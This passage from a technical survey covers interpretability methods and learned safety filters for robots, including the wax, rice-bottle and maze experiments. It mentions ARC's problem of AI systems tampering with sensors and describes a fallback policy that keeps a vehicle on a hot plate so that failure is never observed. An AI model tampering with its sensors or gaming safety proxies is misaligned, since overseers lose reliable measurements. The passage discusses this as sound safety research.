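*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes early versions of this approach. The first chose the parts with the highest attribution for each input, and later ones learned which parts mattered. By 2026, researchers had decomposed a transformer with 28 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops another such method, which again searches for the smallest set of parts that is necessary and sufficient for each output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links each part to the features it reads or writes in the activations, and reports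 interpretable, editable parts in language models as large as Qwen-3-8B (about eight billion parameters).

To save computation, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* decomposes only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This suits an inspector who already suspects a particular failure, but a mechanism used only outside the chosen data may stay hidden. Even a full decomposition uses data to determine which parts are needed for each input, so a danger missing from the data remains hard to study.

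Most of this work concerns language models. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* instead examines an agent that learns a model of its environment and has to use its memory. It reports that a small subset of the agent's weights is enough to control its behaviour. This shows which weights are sufficient for a task, but not which distinctions the agent never learned.

### When an autoencoder finds nothing

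A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate features in superposition. It is trained to reproduce the original network's activations while using only a few of its own units at a time, so that each unit ideally corresponds to one feature.

DuPlessie trained an autoencoder on an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The agent's last hidden layer had 512 neurons, and the autoencoder had 2,048 units, of which it could use 50 at once. Some units were easy to interpret. Unit 55, for example, was active in about 1% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it discouraged the agent from turning back.

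However, about 80% of the units never activated in 1,000 test games, leaving roughly 410, fewer than the 512 neurons they were meant to explain. DuPlessie notes that some of the inactive units might respond to situations that did not arise in those games. The agent could therefore have a feature for "trapped between two ghosts" even if an inspector found no unit for it.

The training objective makes rare features especially easy to miss. Suppose dropping a feature adds its squared size to the reconstruction error whenever the feature is present. Dropping a feature of size 1 that appears in one frame in a thousand adds 0.001 to the average error. Dropping one of size 0.1 that is always present adds 0.01, ten times as much. An autoencoder with limited capacity therefore gets a lower error by keeping the second, even if the first marks the only dangerous frames. *Decomposition of Small Transformer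 Models* adds that a feature can split into several, so different autoencoders may produce different lists of features for the same network.

### When a probe succeeds or fails

Linear probes have a similar limit. In MemoryDT, the first observation shows both the instruction and the targets, which together determine the correct turn. But a linear probe for the correct turn would fail on that observation's embedding. The turn depends on whether two facts match, and a linear classifier that uses these two facts can get at most three of the four combinations right. Separate probes for the instruction and the targets could both succeed. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the information is present but not linearly decodable.

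A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information, as the edited CoinRun network illustrated. The same is true of language models. Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations, so the activations contain everything in the prompt, including details that don't affect the answer.

Maps of which pixels influence an agent need the same caution. Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 finding that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretability claims by experiment. They add up the influence of all the pixels in each object, track the totals through training, and check them against behaviour. For example, in a version of Pong with two balls, they let agents reach either ball but not both, and swapped the colours to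 check whether the agents were just following pixel values.

There may also be a theoretical limit to what anyone can learn from a network's internals. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the AI alignment research organisation ARC, uses a test for prime numbers as an analogy. Every prime passes the Fermat test, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561. A program that relies on this test treats both alike, although they pass for different reasons. Better tests can tell primes from these composites. ARC asks whether a network could produce the same output through two distinct mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart, even with full access to the network. It knows of no such case, but the article's author puts only about a 20% chance on a general rule that would exclude such cases and also solve ARC's problem of AI systems tampering with sensors.

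### Comparing matched inputs

Changing one fact in the input, as in the Frozen T-Maze signal test and Bloom's swap of the key for a ball, avoids some of these problems. Such a test needs no theory of the embeddings, and it measures the effect on the agent's choice, after all the layers that could merge the two inputs. But it covers only the differences and scenes that the tester thinks to try. Swapping only the instruction would have shown that MemoryDT responds correctly to keys and balls, but would have missed the decoys.

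The two methods work well together. Bloom used the weights to choose two squares out of 49, then used matched inputs to check the prediction. An inspector can also start with matched inputs. If a pair produces the same response, the inspector can compare the activations layer by layer to find where the difference between the inputs disappears.

Changing the activations directly is less straightforward, because it may produce a state that no real input does. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this is harmless when the unnatural part of the change lies in the null space of the weights that follow, since those weights remove it. Otherwise, the change may activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, and the experimenter may mistake that pathway for the normal mechanism.

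### Recognition regret and decision regret

Once an agent has failed, it helps to know whether its encoder discarded the necessary information or its later layers used it badly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agent's loss into two parts:

recognition regret = best score possible from the images − best score possible from the encoder's output

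decision regret = best score possible from the encoder's output − the agent's score

In one example, an agent moves between three states and receives a reward only in the last. The best possible score is 4.263. If the encoder reports a random state 10% of the time, the best score falls to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the agent also takes a random action 10% of the time, its score falls further to 3.680, which gives a decision regret of 0.312.

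When a trained agent fails in a new environment, Hüyük and colleagues estimate the two parts of its regret by retraining it. They first keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the layers that choose actions. The improvement is the decision regret. Then they retrain the whole agent, and any further improvement is the recognition regret.

The researchers tried this in a maze where the player needs a key to open a door. In training, the colour of the key and door always showed where the door was, but in the test both were grey. They also used a version of Pong that always played out the same way, with a bar on the screen that counted frames, so an agent could learn to time its moves by the bar. In the test, the game started from new positions. They hid parts of the image from some agents to control what they could learn. The maximum regret is 1.

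| Agent | Total regret in the test | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, whole image | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, colours hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Maze, true door hidden among false ones | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Pong, whole image | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 |
| Pong, only the frame counter | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |

The Pong agent given the whole image encoded almost everything it needed for the new starting positions but used it badly, since retraining only the later layers recovered nearly all the lost performance. The split between missing and badly used information is less certain for the maze agent given the whole image, because its recognition regret varied between runs by more than its average of 0.264.

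Making an encoder smaller does not necessarily help. Hüyük and colleagues reduced the output of the maze agent's encoder from 64 channels, hoping it would stop recording irrelevant colours. Decision regret fell, but the encoder came to rely on colour instead of the door's position, so recognition regret rose and the total did not improve.

Decision regret can be high even when the encoder has lost the important distinction. In the braking example, the features merge the empty lane with the occupied one, and pedestrians are present in 5% of encounters. The car that never brakes loses 5 per encounter. Always braking, the best policy with the same two features, loses 0.95, and a car that recognised pedestrians would lose nothing. The decision regret is therefore 5 − 0.95 = 4.05, while the recognition regret is only 0.95.

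If a van hides the pedestrian from the camera, the recognition regret drops to zero. Even the best policy that uses the images would have to brake every time, so a better encoder would not help. Hüyük and colleagues' method also requires rewards from the environment where the agent fails, so someone must already have found the failure.

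## A cooking robot that cannot see heat or contents

A better encoder does not help a car detect a pedestrian who is hidden from its camera by a van. Robots that handle food or hot materials have the same problem, because an ordinary colour camera does not record temperature or the contents of a closed container. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested both cases on a Franka Research 3 robot arm. In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must not let the wax overheat. In the other, it tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. Each task compared a robot that used only a colour camera with one that also had a sensor for the hidden quantity.

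### A world model and its safety filter

A *latent world model* is a network that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions. The one for the wax task has four parts:

- The encoder combines the latest observation with the model's previous prediction to produce a latent, z.
- The dynamics network predicts the next latent, z′, from the current latent and an action.
- The decoder turns a latent back into an image, which training compares with the real image.
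- The safety classifier gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which should be negative if the situation is unsafe.

By feeding each predicted latent back into the dynamics network, the model can work through a whole sequence of actions before the arm moves.

The safety filter lets the robot's ordinary policy act unless the world model predicts danger, in which case a *fallback policy* takes over. The wax filter bases this decision on a value function:

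V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]}

Here γ is 0.9999, so the first term almost disappears. V(z) is then roughly the lowest safety score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can. Because V takes the minimum, later high scores cannot make up for a low one. The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest expected V, and the filter switches to it when V for the predicted next latent is 0.3 or less.

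Kim and colleagues trained the value function and the fallback policy on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps (about five seconds at the wax model's three steps per second), so the filter can respond only to what the latents contain. Training also uses the safety classifier's errors to adjust the encoder, which encourages it to keep whatever distinguishes safe images from unsafe ones. But the encoder cannot distinguish a safe pan from an unsafe one if they look the same.

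### Wax on a hot plate

People collected the training data by controlling the arm remotely for 180 trajectories, moving the pan only up and down. An infrared camera on the wrist recorded the heat. A program labelled a frame as a failure if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image was above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold corresponds to 72°C, although an earlier version of the paper gives 77°C. The colour camera shows heat only indirectly, when some of the wax has visibly melted.

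In the tests, the ordinary policy held the pan over the hot plate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. Kim and colleagues ran each filter 20 times. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter lifted it in 3 trials, a failure rate of 85%. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two lift rates (80–100% and 4–39%) are far apart.

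The colour-only filter failed even though it intervened early. On average it took over when the infrared brightness was 0.587, well below the limit, while the filter with both cameras took over at 0.695. But the colour-only filter's fallback policy then usually kept the pan where it was, so early intervention alone was not evidence of caution.

### Avoiding the sight of a failure

A simulation called the *Thermal Unicycle* helps explain why a fallback policy would stay in a dangerous place. A small vehicle drives around a plane with a round hot plate in the middle. The vehicle's heat, a number from 0 to 1, rises on the plate and falls twice as fast elsewhere. The vehicle fails if its heat exceeds 0.8. Infrared images always show the heat, but colour images don't show that the vehicle has burnt until it leaves the plate.

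Kim and colleagues placed the cool, stationary vehicle on the plate. With infrared and colour images, the fallback policy accelerated the vehicle off the plate before it overheated. With colour images alone, the policy kept the vehicle there, which avoided observing the failure but did not prevent it.

The value function shows how this can happen. Suppose the classifier gives +1 to a vehicle that looks undamaged and −1 to one that looks burnt. Every vehicle on the plate looks undamaged, so staying keeps the score at +1 for as long as the model imagines. Suppose also that 30% of the vehicles that leave the plate in the training data turn out to be burnt. The expected value of leaving is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the fallback policy stays. (These numbers are invented, but the preference is the same for any share of burnt vehicles above zero.)

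The burnt appearance is a proxy for overheating. It was a fair proxy in the training data because the vehicles moved at random and often left the plate. But the fallback policy controls whether the burnt appearance occurs, and it can keep the vehicle looking safe by never leaving the plate. The dashboard light in the imitation-learning example had a similar flaw, since it came on only if the car itself braked.

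The colour-only model's fallback policy let the simulated vehicle overheat, even though the model's classification errors suggested it was too cautious. When Kim and colleagues tested the model on the vehicle's current state, it wrongly reported danger in 10.4% of cases and wrongly reported safety in only 1.3%.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice task, the camera shows rice on the table but not inside the bottle. The second robot also had a GelSight touch sensor, which records how a soft pad deforms against an object. These readings can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. The colour-only model had the same design, with zeros in place of the touch readings.

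This task used a simpler kind of filter:

1. The ordinary policy proposes a sequence of 16 actions, lasting about a second.
2. The world model predicts the result in eight frames and estimates the probability of a spill in each.
3. If the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first eight actions and plans again.
4. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over and, for instance, stops the arm.

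Kim and colleagues let the policy tilt a filled bottle 50 times and examined the predictions for the action sequences that caused spills, defined as more than five grains of rice on the table. For many of these sequences, the colour-only model predicted a lower chance of a spill than the model with touch sensing did.

This difference had barely shown in an overall measure of accuracy, the F₁ score, which combines two kinds of error into a number between 0 and 1. On a separate set of predictions, the colour-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch 0.991. The score here measures how well a model identifies safe outcomes. About three quarters of the outcomes were safe and easy to predict, so a few missed spills hardly lowered the score.

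Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where the two models disagreed, which they put at only about 1% of the total. The model with touch was right in about 75% of them. In 39%, the colour-only model had predicted a safe outcome but the rice spilled.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues say the wax robot has an *estimation gap*, meaning its latent does not show whether the robot is safe now. The rice robot has a *prediction gap*. Its latent shows a spill once rice is on the table, but doesn't reliably show that one is coming.

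Both gaps arise because the colour images leave out a fact about the present, either the temperature of the wax or whether the bottle contains rice. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety goes wrong. By that rule, both robots fail when they form their latents, before they predict anything. The gaps have different names because of how the researchers defined failure in the experiments. If every tilt of a full bottle had been labelled unsafe, the rice robot would have had an estimation gap too.

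The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. A spill eventually becomes visible, so the colour-only rice model can learn what one looks like and assign it some probability, even if too low. Engineers can compensate by lowering the probability threshold for intervening. The wax can exceed its limit without any clear change in the colour image, so the model may have no useful probability to correct.

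Traditional control methods handle hidden quantities differently. Engineers first list the variables that matter, such as temperature, and write down how each one changes. A *Kalman filter*, a standard estimation method, then estimates each variable and the likely error. Suppose it estimates that the wax is at 70°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 16% chance that the wax is above 72°C. That risk is too high, so the controller can lift the pan, which its equations show will cool the wax.

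A learned latent state may have no variable for temperature. The model then has no temperature estimate whose margin of error could prompt caution, and it does not connect lifting the pan with cooling. It can predict the next colour image accurately and with justified confidence while the wax overheats. A missing quantity is therefore worse than an uncertain one, because the controller can plan around uncertainty only in quantities it represents.

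For the same reason, general methods for detecting a model's mistakes may not help. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the model's predicted latent differs from the one it infers from the next observation. This addresses optimistic predictions about things the latents contain. But if both latents leave out the temperature, they can match exactly at any temperature. An earlier filter, UNISafe, uses disagreement among several predictors to flag unfamiliar latents. Overheated wax that looks like cool wax would produce a familiar latent, so UNISafe could miss it too.

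### Measuring what a sensor reveals

Kim and colleagues wanted to know in advance whether a sensor provides enough information for a safety filter. They measured the *mutual information* between an observation X and the safety label Y, which is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The *entropy* H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation. If a share p of the frames are unsafe, then H(Y) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The ratio I(Y; X) / H(Y) is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label.

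Calculating H(Y | X) exactly would require the true probability P of danger for every possible image, which nobody has. Kim and colleagues instead froze the world model's image encoder and trained a linear probe on its output to estimate that probability. Let Q be the probe's estimate. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. The probe's average error on new data, measured as −log of the probability it gave to the correct label, estimates the *cross-entropy* H(P, Q).
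2. Cross-entropy equals H(Y | X) + D(P ‖ Q), where D is the KL divergence used in the Frozen T-Maze test. D is never negative, so H(Y | X) is at most H(P, Q).
3. Therefore I(Y; X) is at least H(Y) − H(P, Q).

The table gives this lower bound as a share of H(Y), along with the share of frames the probe classified correctly.

| Sensor | Information, wax | Accuracy, wax | Information, simulation | Accuracy, simulation |
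|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.981 |

The colour camera is only a little less accurate than the infrared one, but it provides less than a quarter of the possible information. To see how both can be true, suppose 20 of 100 frames are unsafe, and the wax has visibly melted in 7 of those 20 and in no others. A classifier that reports danger only when it detects melting is right in 87 frames, but it misses 13 of the 20 unsafe ones. A classifier that always reports safety would be right in 80.

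The entropy of the labels is about 0.722 bits. The label is certain for the 7 melted frames. Of the other 93 frames, 13 are unsafe, so the remaining entropy is 0.584 bits per frame, or 0.543 bits averaged over all 100. The colour image therefore provides 0.722 − 0.543 = 0.179 bits, about 25% of the total, while a classifier that always reports safety would provide none.

*Balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on safe frames and accuracy on unsafe frames, also corrects for the large number of safe frames. In the simulation it was 0.738 for colour and 0.966 for infrared. Mutual information separated the two sensors more clearly.

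A low score may mean that the sensor missed the danger, that the encoder discarded the relevant information, or that the information is in a form a linear probe cannot use. The probe also examines each image separately, so the score leaves out anything the world model could infer from earlier images. The wax scores are also based on little data. Kim and colleagues recorded 40 new trajectories and used 32 to train the probe, 4 to adjust its probabilities, and only 4 for the final measurement.

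The method also requires safety labels, and in the wax task these came from the infrared camera. A team with only a colour camera would need some other way to measure temperature to discover that the camera was inadequate. The diagnostic can help a team choose sensors only for dangers it has already identified and labelled.

### Extra sensors used only in training

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera would solve the wax problem but may not be practical. Kim and colleagues tried using the infrared camera only during training. Their third world model receives only colour images, but its decoder has to reproduce both the colour and infrared images.

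| Filter | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter took over |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour only, with infrared used in training | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The new training cannot add information to the colour images. The encoder's information score was 0.15, similar to that of the ordinary colour-only model. However, the new model predicted the results of actions well. Its F₁ score for future safety was 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received both kinds of image.

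A model can learn which action is safer without knowing the current temperature. Suppose that holding the pan over the plate for a few seconds warms the wax by 2°C, while lifting it cools the wax by 2°C. Lifting leaves the wax 4°C cooler than holding, whether it starts at 60°C or 71°C. Training a model to predict infrared images rewards it for learning this difference, but training it to predict only colour images provides little training signal, because the wax often looks the same after either action.

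Cool wax and nearly overheated wax can produce the same colour image, so they share a latent and belong to the same fibre. That fibre is contaminated for "keep holding", which is safe only when the wax is cool, but not for "lift", which is safe in both cases. The filter can therefore learn what to do, but not exactly when. If the robot had to keep the wax between two temperatures, lifting would be wrong whenever the wax was too cool, and this kind of training would be much less useful.

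Training with the infrared images may also have led the encoder to keep faint colour cues or to track how long the pan had been over the plate. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the improvement came from better latents or better predictions.

The filter trained with infrared, however, timed its lifts poorly. The filter with both cameras usually waited until the wax was close to the limit of 0.75, while the one trained with infrared took over at 0.522 on average, so it often took the pan off the heat before it needed to. Its timing also varied almost three times as much, so some of its 20 lifts may have come too late. The lift rate would still include these, because it measures only whether the arm lifted the pan.

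### A more cautious threshold

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and adjusted the probability at which each filter intervenes. They set this threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses recorded failures, here the 50 spills, to limit how often the filter accepts a dangerous action. They aimed to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, because that model had given very low probabilities to real spills.

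They then tested each filter 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one. The empty bottle had nothing to spill, so every intervention in those tests was unnecessary.

| Filter | Filled bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured | Empty bottle: needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Colour and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

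Both filters let through 14% of the spills, close to the target, but the colour-only filter did so by stopping most pours. It allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle and 18% from an empty one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so its response hardly depended on what was in the bottle. As Mootz and colleagues point out, calibration limits missed dangers for any latent, but how often the filter refuses a safe action depends on the latent.

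Calibration works here because stopping the arm is a safe response to a possible spill. It would not have helped the colour-only wax filter, which already intervened early on average. A more cautious threshold would have made that filter hand control even sooner to a fallback policy that usually left the pan on the heat.

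## A maze robot whose world model leaves out an obstacle

The cooking robot's colour camera did not record the temperature of the wax, so a better encoder could not have solved the problem. Mootz and colleagues, by contrast, studied a simulated robot whose camera shows an obstacle clearly but whose world model's encoder discards it.

The robot is a ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze to a goal. The maze has seven open squares, and in each episode a block fills one of them at random. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity, along with two consecutive camera images, which are the only inputs that show the block.

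Each action is five pushes on the ball. A safety filter checks each action first, and if it refuses the action, the ball brakes. An action is a *hazard* if it makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while the ball slows down afterwards. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

### How training can leave out the block

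The world model follows a design from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). It learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. Its training loss measures the distance between this prediction and the encoder's latent for the next observation.

The wax robot's decoder had to reproduce whole images, so leaving out a visible object would have increased its loss. The maze model has no such decoder. If its encoder leaves out the block, the block is missing from both the prediction and the target, so the two can still match.

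An encoder that gave every image the same latent would even have a loss of zero. Designers prevent this with an extra training term, such as one that rewards latents for being spread out. But Toso and colleagues prove that an encoder can minimise both terms and still drop what a controller needs. Consider a constructed system with two numbers, u and s, and an action a:

u′ = 2u + a

s′ = 0.5s + a

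If the encoder keeps only s, the model can predict every next latent exactly, and the latents can be as spread out as the extra term requires. But u doubles at every step unless the actions correct it, and a controller that receives only s cannot determine which correction to make.

Their remedy is *endpoint inverse dynamics*, which trains another network to recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latents. After two actions, a₀ and a₁, the system above reaches

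u₂ = 4u₀ + 2a₀ + a₁

s₂ = 0.25s₀ + 0.5a₀ + a₁

The second equation alone has many solutions, but the two together determine both actions, so the encoder has to keep u as well as s. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if the network recovers sufficiently varied actions exactly, the encoder has kept every direction of the state that the actions can reach. They also tested whether a simple feedback controller could balance a simulated pole. It failed in all ten trials with the usual training and succeeded in all ten with the new term.

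The maze model's training includes this term, but the term probably does not prevent the model from leaving out the block, because no push can move the block. This is an inference from the theorem, which does not cover obstacles. The block affects the ball only when they touch, so leaving it out makes predictions worse only at those moments. If contact occurred in 2% of transitions and added a squared error of 0.25 each time, the average loss would rise by 0.005.

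The encoder can also keep the block and still reach a low loss. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEPA-Bisim* that an encoder can minimise this kind of loss by keeping a static background, since something that never changes is easy to predict. Only a test of the latents can therefore show whether the encoder has kept the block or dropped it.

### Measuring the harm from merged states

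The same research group had already proposed a way to measure how much a merger matters. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues define the *fibre defect*. Let h(x) measure how safe state x is, and choose one reference state x_z on the fibre of each latent z. The defect is

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over the reachable states x on that fibre

Every reachable state on the fibre then has a safety value of at least h(x_z) − D(z). Suppose h is the gap between the ball and the nearest obstacle. If the gap is 1.5 in the reference state and 0.2 in another state with the same latent, the defect D(z) is at least 1.3. A filter that computes safety from the reference state therefore needs a margin of at least 1.3.

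Prediction error does not reveal this defect. In one simulation, a cart balanced a pole on a short track, and the encoder kept the pole's motion but not the cart's position. Two runs produced identical latents and prediction errors, yet the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. In a second test, the researchers trained 30 encoders normally and 30 with an extra term that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The extra term cut the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, but the two groups' prediction errors overlapped.

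Calculating the fibre defect requires the robot's true state, but a log of real actions may record only whether each action was safe or a hazard. With such labels, the defect reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as one fibre contains both outcomes, so it cannot be used to rank encoders. In practice, the log would also not show any contaminated fibres, because two logged images almost never produce exactly the same latent.

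For the maze, Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard, where a transition is one recorded action and its outcome. Here is a constructed example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20) / 100 = 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of the safe transitions if it is to accept no hazard:

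1. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one.
2. Refusing a cell also refuses all the safe transitions in it. Together, these are the transitions that the overlap counts.
3. A filter that refuses only these cells accepts no hazard and refuses no other safe transition, so the overlap is the exact minimum.

If the filter refused only cell C, it would refuse 20 safe transitions instead of 50, but it would accept 2 of the 12 hazards.

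The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For any encoder, it would be 1 if all transitions were in one cell and 0 if each had its own cell, so a fair comparison uses the same number of cells for each encoder. The study divided 96,000 training transitions into 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. If hazards were spread evenly, each cell would contain about 18, so a latent that carried no information about danger would have an overlap close to 1.

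### A guarantee that does not require seeing the block

In practice, a filter can make finer distinctions than one decision per cell. The maze filters use a classifier that gives each latent and action a danger score, and they refuse the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold, as it did for the rice-pouring robot:

1. Choose the largest acceptable probability δ of accepting a hazard. Here it is 2%.
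2. Collect n hazards that were not used in training. The study used 598, each from a different episode.
3. Multiply δ by n + 1 and round down. Here 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which gives 11.
4. Use the 11th lowest of the 598 scores as the threshold.

The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below this threshold, which places it among the 11 lowest of all 599 scores. If the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains. The probability of accepting it is therefore at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

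This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if the classifier has no information about the block. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would still accept only about 1.8% of hazards, but it would accept the same small share of safe actions.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) surveys how engineers use the guarantees of conformal prediction to design and check autonomous systems. But the guarantee is an average, so it can hide a high miss rate for one kind of hazard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block and the rest involve walls. A filter that misses 15 of the block hazards and 3 of the wall hazards has a miss rate of 1.8% overall but 15% for block hazards.

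It is generally impossible to guarantee the same miss rate in every individual situation without further assumptions about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports a proof of this for arbitrary continuous distributions. Engineers who know about the block could still limit the miss rate for block hazards by calibrating the filter on those hazards alone. Because the latent leaves out the block, the filter would then probably refuse many more safe actions.

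The filter also needs a safe fallback, as in the rice task. In all 2,500 runs the researchers checked, ten braking actions stopped the ball with no later contact.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

The researchers compared three designs:

- **Planner's latent.** They train the world model without safety labels, then train a classifier on its latent.
- **Jointly trained latent.** They use the same kind of encoder but also train the world model to predict the safety labels.
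- **Separate safety latent.** They leave the world model unchanged and train a second, smaller encoder for the filter. The planner still uses the original latent.

All three encoders receive the same images. For the comparison below, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each latent and calibrated each one at 2%.

| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
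|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the theory predicts. But the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of block hazards, more than five times the rate of the filter on the separate safety latent. It also refused almost twice as many safe actions.

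The separate latent also had the lowest overlap when the cells were smaller or larger. With twice as many groups of latents, for example, its overlap was 0.37, compared with 0.84–0.86 for the planner's latent and 0.78–0.81 for the jointly trained one. The difference in refusals depends more on the calibration level. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, respectively, but at 20% they all refused about 4%.

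Refusals also depend on how well the classifier uses its input. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the full state, compared with 16.1% when it received the separate safety latent, even though the full state contains all the relevant information, including the block's position. The safety encoder had probably put that information in a form that was easier for the classifier to use.

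### Moving only the block

To test directly whether each latent retained information about the block, the researchers made 600 *scene pairs*. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity, goal and proposed action. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
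|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both scenes in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Pairs the filter judged correctly in both scenes | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was right in exactly one scene of every pair. In the refused pairs it stopped the ball when the way was clear, and in the accepted pairs it let the ball hit something.

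Moving the block changed the planner's latent slightly. The median distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.000012 times the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. A classifier would have to magnify this difference more than 80,000 times to match that typical distance. In the separate safety latent, the median distance within a pair was 0.88 times the typical distance. Both encoders received the same images, so this is clear evidence that the information was lost in the planner's encoder.

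The filter on the planner's latent had almost no information about the block, but it may have caught most block hazards by using the ball's position and speed as proxies. Suppose the ball is moving quickly towards the next square. If the block is equally likely to be in any of the six squares that the ball does not occupy, there is a one-in-six chance that it is in the way, which is high enough for a cautious filter to refuse the action. If the ball is moving slowly, it may be able to brake in time wherever the block is, so the filter can accept the action.

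Such a rule would treat both scenes of a pair the same way, as the filter did, and would refuse many safe moves. But the researchers did not test which quantities the classifier relied on. A tester could check this by changing only the ball's speed in the 484 refused pairs and seeing when the filter starts to accept the action.

A classifier that received only the ball's position and velocity complicates this interpretation, because it refused 55.6% of safe actions, compared with 30.2% for the classifier on the planner's latent. The latent may encode the ball's distance from the fixed walls in a more useful form, or it may contain other helpful information. Given the scene pairs, that other information is unlikely to be the block's position.

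Monitoring prediction errors, as the filter in *When World Models Lie* does, would probably not reveal the omission in time. If the predicted and inferred latents both leave out the block, they may not differ noticeably until the ball hits it.

### What happens when the planner is running

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in the same 150 episodes. In 109 of these, the ball and the goal were on the same side of the block, so the ball could reach the goal. The first two columns below cover these 109 episodes, and the last two cover all 150. "Stopped" means that the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything within 60 actions.

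| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the filter on the separate safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two latent filters prevented more contacts, partly by stopping the ball in most episodes. The difference between 3% and 1% for block contacts is only a few episodes, so it is weak evidence about which filter handles the block better.

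The 2% guarantee does not directly apply to these runs because the researchers calibrated the filters with random actions. The planner chooses actions that lead towards a goal, so its hazards may be different. Even if the guarantee applied, it would limit the chance of accepting each hazard, not the chance of an accident over a whole episode. If the planner proposed ten hazards in one episode, the chance that the filter accepts at least one could be as high as 20%.

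### Why adding safety labels to the world model changed little

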